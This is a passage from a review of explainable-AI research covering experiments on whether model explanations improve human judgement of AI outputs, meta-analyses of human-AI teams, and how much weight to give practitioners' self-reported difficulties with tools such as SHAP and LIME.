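In an *error-detection* experiment, participants see a mix of correct and wrong outputs, and researchers count how many wrong ones they reject. The comparison group sees the same outputs without explanations. Researchers also have to count how many correct outputs people reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. A decision experiment can also serve as an error-detection experiment if researchers report the results for correct and wrong outputs separately.

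### Fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, ran an early experiment on how real analysts make decisions. Three professionals used a system they already knew to judge whether payments to an online retailer were fraudulent. The model's predictions were uncertain for all of these payments, and about half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

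The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models made of decision trees) and listed the six features with the largest contributions.

| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 seconds |
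| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 seconds |

The analysts' accuracy fell from 62% with the data only to 51% when they saw the score, a drop that was significant only under the researchers' lenient threshold (p = 0.08). With explanations, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher than with the score alone, but still lower than with the data only. Neither of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest benefit was that the analysts worked faster with the score, whether or not they had explanations.

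The many transactions give a fairly good picture of these three analysts but little evidence about others. One analyst who distrusted the score, or followed it blindly, could have shifted every average. The statistical tests treated each transaction as a separate observation, so they understate this uncertainty. All three analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the changes. The experiment is still good evidence that explanations don't automatically help professionals, even with real data and a familiar system.

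A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), made the fraud experiment more realistic by removing some of its simplifications. It found no evidence that the three explanation methods it tested added any value, so the gain over the score alone remains unconfirmed.

### Visual puzzles and legal reasoning

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students answered visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, while their average confidence on a five-point scale went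 from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%). Since everyone saw an explanation at the last stage, some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle again.

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. Each student answered ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the others saw AI answers, six right and four wrong. The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one. Error recovery was 16.2% for students who also saw a written explanation from a language model, and 37.5% for those who also saw the AI's stated probability for each possible answer.

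The overall difference in error recovery among the four groups with AI help was not significant (p = .055). If the kinds of help were equally good, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in 18. The students with written explanations also followed more of the AI's correct answers (84.2% compared with 75.8%), which made up for much of their poor error recovery. Weighting the six right and four wrong AI answers gives them an accuracy of 57.0%:

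$$0.6 \times 84.2\% + 0.4 \times 16.2\% \approx 57.0\%$$

The group with probabilities scored 60.5%. Unaided students scored only 24.6%, but someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%.

The gap in error recovery has other possible causes. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from a neural network built for these puzzles. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that that group's AI would get four wrong, and one group's puzzles may have been harder. Participants had to choose the right answer from eight, so someone who spotted an AI error but chose another wrong answer got no credit. The 16.2% figure therefore understates how often people noticed errors.

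According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a commentary on the research, the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence in AI and reliance on it. In the latest version, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task. This narrower claim fits their evidence much better, especially the third experiment, in which written explanations did best.

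In that experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. As before, the AI got six right and four wrong.

| Help | Followed correct AI answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
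| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students given the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%, and even they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions because readers don't have to translate words into shapes. A reader can also check a claim about an argument by rereading the argument.

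The content of the explanations may matter as much as their form. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options for each LSAT question, so students probably read something about the right answer even when the model chose a wrong one. These comments could help someone answer the question even if the comments didn't describe how the model reached its own answer. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only its chosen answer.

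### Members of the public judging credit decisions

The FCA, which helped run the surveys of British financial firms, has also published an experiment on explanations. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online. Each participant saw an algorithm's decisions on five invented credit applications, two correct and three wrong, and accepted or challenged each decision.

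The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of explanation. The first and simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants. The second showed which features the algorithm used and how much each mattered. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The last three columns below show the difference from the first group in percentage points.

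| Outcome | Available data | Important features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Caught wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught excessive weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught failure to use a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

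People who learned more about the algorithm felt more confident but were worse, on average, at judging its decisions, even though they were 16 to 18 points better at identifying its most important feature. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its own logic instead of asking whether the logic made sense. In one scenario, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £280,000 because it never took her income into account. Knowing the rule explains the refusal, but people still have to use their own judgement to see that the rule is bad.

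The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that explanations are worse than no explanation. The average also depends on the choice of scenarios. The losses came entirely from the two decisions with faulty logic, but the second and third kinds of explanation slightly helped people notice wrong input data. If most of a lender's errors came from wrong data, those explanations might do more good than harm. The researchers also decided which refusals were wrong using their own simplified model of who would miss a payment, and a real lender might have other reasons to refuse.

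### Factory inspectors and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found clear benefits from explanations in two experiments with experts doing realistic work. In the first, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All saw an AI's quality score for each product, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had apparently found a defect. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either an AI's score alone or a score and a heatmap.

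| Outcome | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct AI predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong AI predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the scores on normal and abnormal images. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 12 points for the workers and from 1 to 8 for the radiologists. Neither group took significantly longer with heatmaps.

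The heatmaps improved both kinds of judgement among the workers, which calibrated trust requires. A worker can compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing, so a heatmap can help even if it doesn't fully explain the model.

The radiologists improved for a different reason. They followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. At these rates, the heatmaps would increase the number of correct decisions as long as the AI was wrong in no more than about 58% of cases. Missing a lesion is usually worse than a false alarm, but the radiologists identified the same share of diseased X-rays (90.4%) with and without heatmaps.

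Explanations can also help people decide when to hand a task to an AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts could make predictions themselves or delegate them to an AI. Those who first received explanations of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. An experiment that only measured whether people accept or reject an AI's answer would miss this benefit.

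### Reviews of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Experiments that provided explanations did not have significantly different results from those that didn't. This is weaker evidence about explanations than a direct comparison, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants.

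Haag's analysis makes the direct comparison, with 7,706 participants. The average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations was statistically significant, but it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a non-significant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

The small average seems to reflect small effects in most experiments, rather than a mix of large benefits in some and harm in others. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed about the same, and chance could explain most of the remaining variation. The analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, and it excludes studies in which people saw explanations after a task to help them learn for the next one.

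Explanations may help more when people can learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review according to whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. In conditions with explanations, people working with AI but without feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback, they probably did better, by 0.30 standard deviations.

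Feedback could plausibly explain that difference, because people who learn which outputs were wrong can discover what the explanations look like in those cases. But the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

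### Ratings compared with performance

Several experiments measured both how participants rated explanations and how well participants performed. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with *placebic* ones, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, and with no explanation. People given explanations they could act on scored significantly higher, but the survey ratings did not differ significantly. A researcher using only the survey might have concluded that empty explanations were as good as useful ones.

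*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) likewise found that satisfaction was only weakly related to test performance and that people were satisfied with placebic explanations. Its participants made decisions about Social Security, a subject they had no experience with. Specialists would probably recognise an empty explanation in their own field more easily.

Ratings sometimes match performance. The language model's explanations of the LSAT questions received the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and they also led to the best scores. The fraud analysts gave LIME the worst ratings for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it. But they rated TreeInterpreter most favourably overall, even though they were less accurate with it than with the other two methods. The differences in accuracy were too small to prove that the analysts were mistaken. Still, people can notice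 how long a decision takes them, but they need feedback to know whether it was right. Ratings of speed or convenience therefore deserve more weight than ratings of whether an explanation improved someone's decisions.

### Applying the results to practitioners

None of these experiments had participants build or study models. The fraud analysts, factory workers and radiologists were experts in their own fields who used a model's output. The FCA's participants were members of the public, and Cohen and colleagues' students had technical backgrounds but solved puzzles and answered reasoning questions. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of such research, notes that studies often test general users even when the real decisions require expertise.

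Explanations can increase confidence without improving judgement, and this is probably true for practitioners too, since finished charts had a similar effect in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues.

The small average effect on accuracy is weaker evidence about practitioners, because their task is different. A factory worker has a few seconds to judge one product, while a developer usually wants to know whether a model has a fault that affects many outputs. One useful clue could save the developer days of work, even if the explanation would not improve her judgement of individual cases.

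Developers also often get the feedback that most of these experiments lacked. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on snow to recognise wolves, a developer can check by testing the model on wolves without snow. A manager who approves a model after looking at a SHAP chart may get no such feedback for months. She is more like the FCA's participants, who became more willing to accept an algorithm's mistakes after learning how it worked.

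## How much weight self-reported difficulties deserve

Experiments with fraud analysts, factory workers and students can't show what developers struggle with when they use explanation tools at work, so researchers mostly have to ask developers. How far to believe the answers depends on whom they ask and whether those people can know what they are reporting.

### Small samples and missing people

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 of 34 people (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. In Roy and colleagues' survey, 19 of 52 (36.5%) named disagreement as their worst problem. With so few people, chance alone could move either figure a long way. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how far:

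$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the number of people, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives about 29% to 61% for the 15 of 34, and about 25% to 50% for the 19 of 52. The share of practitioners who don't know how to check an explanation could therefore be anywhere from under a third to over half.

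These intervals also assume random sampling, in which every practitioner has the same chance of taking part. Roy and colleagues found 13 of their respondents through personal contacts and referrals, and the other 39 through Facebook groups and LinkedIn. People who refer one another often share the same tools and habits, so their answers probably provide less information than those of 13 practitioners who don't know each other.

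Both percentages cover only people who had used explanation methods. Roy and colleagues turned away 17 of the 30 people they found through contacts for not meeting the conditions for taking part, which included having used XAI. A developer who gave up because she couldn't install SHAP might well have said she had never used XAI.

Leaving such people out can make a difficulty look rarer or more common than it is. Suppose that for every 34 people with a project to describe, another ten had given up because they couldn't find a usable implementation. Including them would raise the share who reported that difficulty from 11.8% to 32% (14 of 44), above the 27% upper limit of the original figure's Wilson interval. The share who didn't know how to check an explanation would fall from 44% to 34%, because the ten never had an explanation to check. A larger survey with the same entry conditions would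 have narrower intervals but the same bias.

### Listed answers and leading wording

People are more likely to name a problem when they see it on a list. Pew Research Center describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, in which 58% of people chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it was one of five options, but only 35% named it when there were no options. Similarly, in Roy and colleagues' survey, the share naming disagreement was 36.5% with a list and 15.4% with a different, open question.

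The difficulties a survey lists also limit what it can find. Moshkovitz and colleagues' list didn't include conflicting explanations, and Roy and colleagues' list didn't include not knowing how to check an explanation. Neither survey could easily have produced the other's main result, so the two don't contradict each other about which problem is worse.

One option in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey combined two problems, understanding the results and explaining them to end users. A data scientist who understands a SHAP chart but can't get a customer to follow it would tick the same box as one who doesn't understand it herself. The published list also had no option for people who had no difficulties. They could leave every box empty, but some people probably tick something when all the choices are problems.

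Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and the medical students who rated statements about XAI may have done this. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports this tendency across several topics and samples. It appeared with true-or-false questions, agreement scales and probability estimates, even when people earned money for accuracy.

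Researchers can measure people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says by giving a random half of respondents the opposite statement. If 80% of one half agree that explanations are easy to understand and 45% of the other half agree that they are hard to understand, the shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of people would agree with both statements, apart from sampling error.

### Why people overrate their understanding

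Even a perfectly worded question has limits when people don't know the answer themselves. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
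2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

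One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. She wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A data scientist who can run SHAP and draw the charts may likewise say she understands it, and in the everyday sense she does.

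Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using SHAP explanations. They tested 40 people under supervision and 107 online, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played lenders on an invented loan website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. A table of 16 loan requests showed each feature in red if it raised the predicted risk and in blue if it lowered it. At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

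| When participants rated themselves | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online participants' self-ratings, but their test scores were poor. They correctly predicted the model's behaviour in an average of 2.66 of the eight questions, compared with 2.85 for the supervised group and 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test hardly changed how people rated themselves. The online participants lowered their ratings only after seeing their results, which is worrying because practitioners seldom get a marked test of how well they read a chart.

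Everyone in the online study saw the explanations before the test, so the study doesn't show whether SHAP improved people's understanding. Some people may also have lowered their self-ratings too far after seeing a low score. *Regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, is a less likely explanation for the drop in ratings. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that it accounts for part of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which non-experts overestimate their abilities. But Chromik and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings and did not single out people who had started high.

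Practitioners may be less prone to the illusion than these participants. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a review of user studies, cites research in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. But experience doesn't remove the problem, because few of the data scientists in the 2020 survey could say what the score axis meant.

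An explanation that feels easy can lead people to make mistakes about what it leaves unspecified. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found charts of feature importance easier than a full description of the model's structure. They understood what the easiest explanations stated well, but understood what those explanations left unspecified poorly. The SHAP value of zero for income in the two-feature loan example can lead to the same mistake, because it doesn't show whether the model uses income.

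### A rule for weighing a report

A self-report is strong evidence if people are much likelier to make it when it is true than when it is false. In symbols:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

The left side is the odds that the report is true once someone has made it. The middle fraction is the odds before the report, and the last fraction is the report's weight. A weight of 1 means the report provides no information.

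In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 understand a chart and 100 don't. If 80% of those who understand it and 70% of those who don't say "I understand", then 150 developers say so and 80 of them are right. A developer's saying "I understand" therefore raises the probability that they do from 50% to only 53%.

Now suppose that installation has failed for half of 200 developers. Of those developers, 95% report a failure, and so do 5% of the rest, perhaps because they misread a warning. Of the 100 people who report a failure, 95 are right, so a report raises the probability that installation failed from 50% to 95%.

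Surveying more people doesn't make a weak kind of self-report more informative. In the example, 70% of people would claim to understand the chart if nobody did, and 80% would if everybody did. A survey of thousands could therefore measure the share of claims precisely and still reveal little about how many people understand the chart. Reports of installation failures are more informative, because their share would range from 5% if nobody had a failure to 95% if everybody did.

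An admission of not understanding can be stronger evidence than a claim to understand. In the same example, 50 people don't claim to understand the chart, and 30 of them (60%) don't understand it.

How far to believe a report also depends on how common the difficulty is. If installation fails for only 5% of developers, even a report of failure with the weight in the example is as likely to be wrong as right.

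### What each kind of report is worth

*Technical faults* come closest to the installation example. A developer is unlikely to miss an error that stops her code, and a colleague can confirm the fault by running the same code. Her explanation of the fault deserves less weight, because she may blame SHAP for a problem in her own data, as several experts did in the *Titanic* study.

People can also observe their own *difficulty choosing a method*. Someone who compared LIME with SHAP for a week and couldn't decide between them has no reason to doubt her own report. But a lack of such reports is weak evidence that choosing is easy, because people who never compare methods have no trouble to report.

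Respondents who ticked *not knowing how to check an explanation* are believable, especially the researchers, who might be embarrassed to admit it. Someone who routinely runs deletion tests is unlikely to tick that box. Those who left it empty are harder to judge, because people who rely on expert knowledge may wrongly believe they know how to check faithfulness. The true share who don't know is therefore more likely to be above 44.1% than below it, at least among people like these respondents. Moshkovitz and colleagues also take the figure as a sign that researchers haven't specified what explanations should achieve. The responses aren't evidence of that cause, because people would be just as likely to tick the box if good tests existed and nobody had told them.

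Among self-reports, practitioners' general claims to understand AI explanations deserve the least weight, because more confident practitioners scored higher in the 2020 survey but lower in the 2024 experiment. A specific admission, such as "I don't know what this axis shows", is far more informative.

Trust is an attitude, so a person's own report is the most direct evidence of it, provided she has no reason to please the interviewer. Her report is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful, or even that she will rely on the model. The experts in Fresz and colleagues' study used SHAP regularly while doubting it.

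Reports of *usefulness* deserve weight when the person could check the result. If a practitioner says an explanation led them to a mislabelled column, others can confirm it, but they can't confirm a general claim that an explanation helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that studies with people should measure task performance rather than whether users find explanations plausible or satisfying.

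### Comparing difficulty with quality

Reports of difficulty are more useful alongside a test of how faithful the explanation is. The test should fit what the developer wants to know.

| Reported difficulty | Measured quality | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Software, charts or documentation | Fix these and keep the method |
| High | Low | The method doesn't suit the model or the question | Change the method, or use an interpretable model |
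| Low | High | None visible, but people may misread the explanation | Test their understanding |
| Low | Low | People are believing wrong explanations | Warn them and require another check before anyone acts |

SHAP on tabular data often belongs in the top row. It did well on several faithfulness tests for neural networks, but data scientists found its charts demanding and described the scores in them incorrectly. Clearer axis labels or some training would be a better response to these difficulties than a new attribution method.

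LIME on images is closer to the second row, because it ranks poorly on faithfulness in Klein and colleagues' benchmark and the search for the right image patches is slow. Better documentation could do harm here. If setup becomes easy but the explanations stay unfaithful, people will stop complaining and more of them will use the explanations.

The additive model in the 2020 exercise shows why the third row still calls for a test. Its charts were faithful and fairly easy to read, but most participants missed the false ages. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes using complementary explanations to prevent such misreadings. For instance, a developer could show the number of people at each age beside the age curve, which would make the surplus of 38-year-olds stand out.

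Explanations that are easy to understand but unfaithful are the most dangerous because nobody complains about them. A language model's fluent explanation of its own answer may fall into this category, depending on the model and the test. A company that sets priorities by counting support requests would spend its money on the problems in the first two rows and never address this one.

### Disputed metrics and ease of use

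Different faithfulness metrics often rank the same explanations differently, so developers shouldn't reject a method because of one low score. But this disagreement doesn't make users' opinions a better measure of faithfulness, because people can't see from a chart whether it matches the model. A metric's weight, like a report's, depends on how much more likely a good score is if the explanation is faithful than if it isn't. A metric that random numbers can pass has a weight close to 1, and developers should ignore it. A test on a model built to behave in a known way can have a high weight, and one such test exposed the DeepLIFT fault in the Captum package.

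Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest checking whether a metric predicts how well people do a particular task. They would treat the usefulness of a property such as stability as a hypothesis to test for each task. If explanations with better scores don't help developers find more faults, the score is irrelevant to debugging.

Another fair objection is that ease of use is part of quality. A faithful explanation that nobody can use has no practical value, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give examples. A counterfactual can describe a model correctly but be useless to an applicant if it depends on her changing her age. A heatmap can correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping her decide what to do next.

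Researchers should report ease and faithfulness separately, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. An explanation that scores 9 out of 10 for ease and 1 for faithfulness averages 5, which makes it look mediocre when it is actually misleading. Users' reports are good evidence of whether the software is slow or awkward, but evidence that people understand the output has to come from a test.

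A less faithful explanation is sometimes acceptable. A summary that leaves out small effects may serve a manager better than a complete account, as long as the omissions don't affect her decision.

### What a better survey would contain

Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey is a good starting point because it compared self-ratings with performance on questions that had known answers. The researchers also preregistered the eight outcomes they would analyse, so they could not choose the most striking results afterwards.

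The survey's weakness was that it recruited people through mailing lists and social media. A better survey would invite a random sample from a list, such as all the developers who build models at several companies. About 385 replies would give a margin of error of five percentage points or less, if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The researchers should therefore publish how many people declined.

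The survey should include anyone who has ever tried to explain a model's output, even if they have since stopped. Those who stopped could describe the last thing they tried, why they gave up and what they do instead. Their answers would show whether people overcome installation trouble or whether it keeps them from using the tools.

Surveys should ask an open-ended question about difficulties before showing any list. Pew Research Center notes that researchers sometimes use an open-ended pilot study to find the most common answers, then offer those as options. Roy and colleagues took their options from forum questions, so the list missed problems that people don't post about. Putting the options in random order and adding "none of these" would reduce other biases.

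The test should cover what a chart leaves out as well as what it shows. One question might be, "Could the model be using income if its SHAP value is zero?" Another might present a chart with a planted fault and ask what the respondent would do next. Telling people that a test is coming isn't enough. Rozenblit and Keil found that such a warning reduced but didn't eliminate the drop in self-ratings, according to Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about their paper.

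Behaviour logs would help where memory is unreliable. With a developer's consent, the software could record error messages and repeated runs, and whether she tried a second method or changed the model afterwards. Chromik and colleagues logged how often participants loaded new loan requests or tried out an invented one. But logs don't show why someone acted. A developer who closes a chart after ten seconds may have understood it or given up, so researchers would still need to interview some of the developers they logged.

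All this takes time, and people drop out of long surveys, as they did from Mozilla's. Researchers could keep the main survey short and give the test to a random quarter of respondents. They could also use those results to replace the two percentages invented above with measured values for how often people claim to understand when they do and when they don't.

If the values were 90% and 20%, the researchers could correct everyone else's answers. If 55% of survey respondents claimed to understand, the corrected estimate would be that half did, because $(55 - 20)/(90 - 20) = 0.5$. If the values were 80% and 70%, as in the invented example, an error of one percentage point in the share of claims would change the estimate by ten points. The researchers would then do better to report only the test scores.
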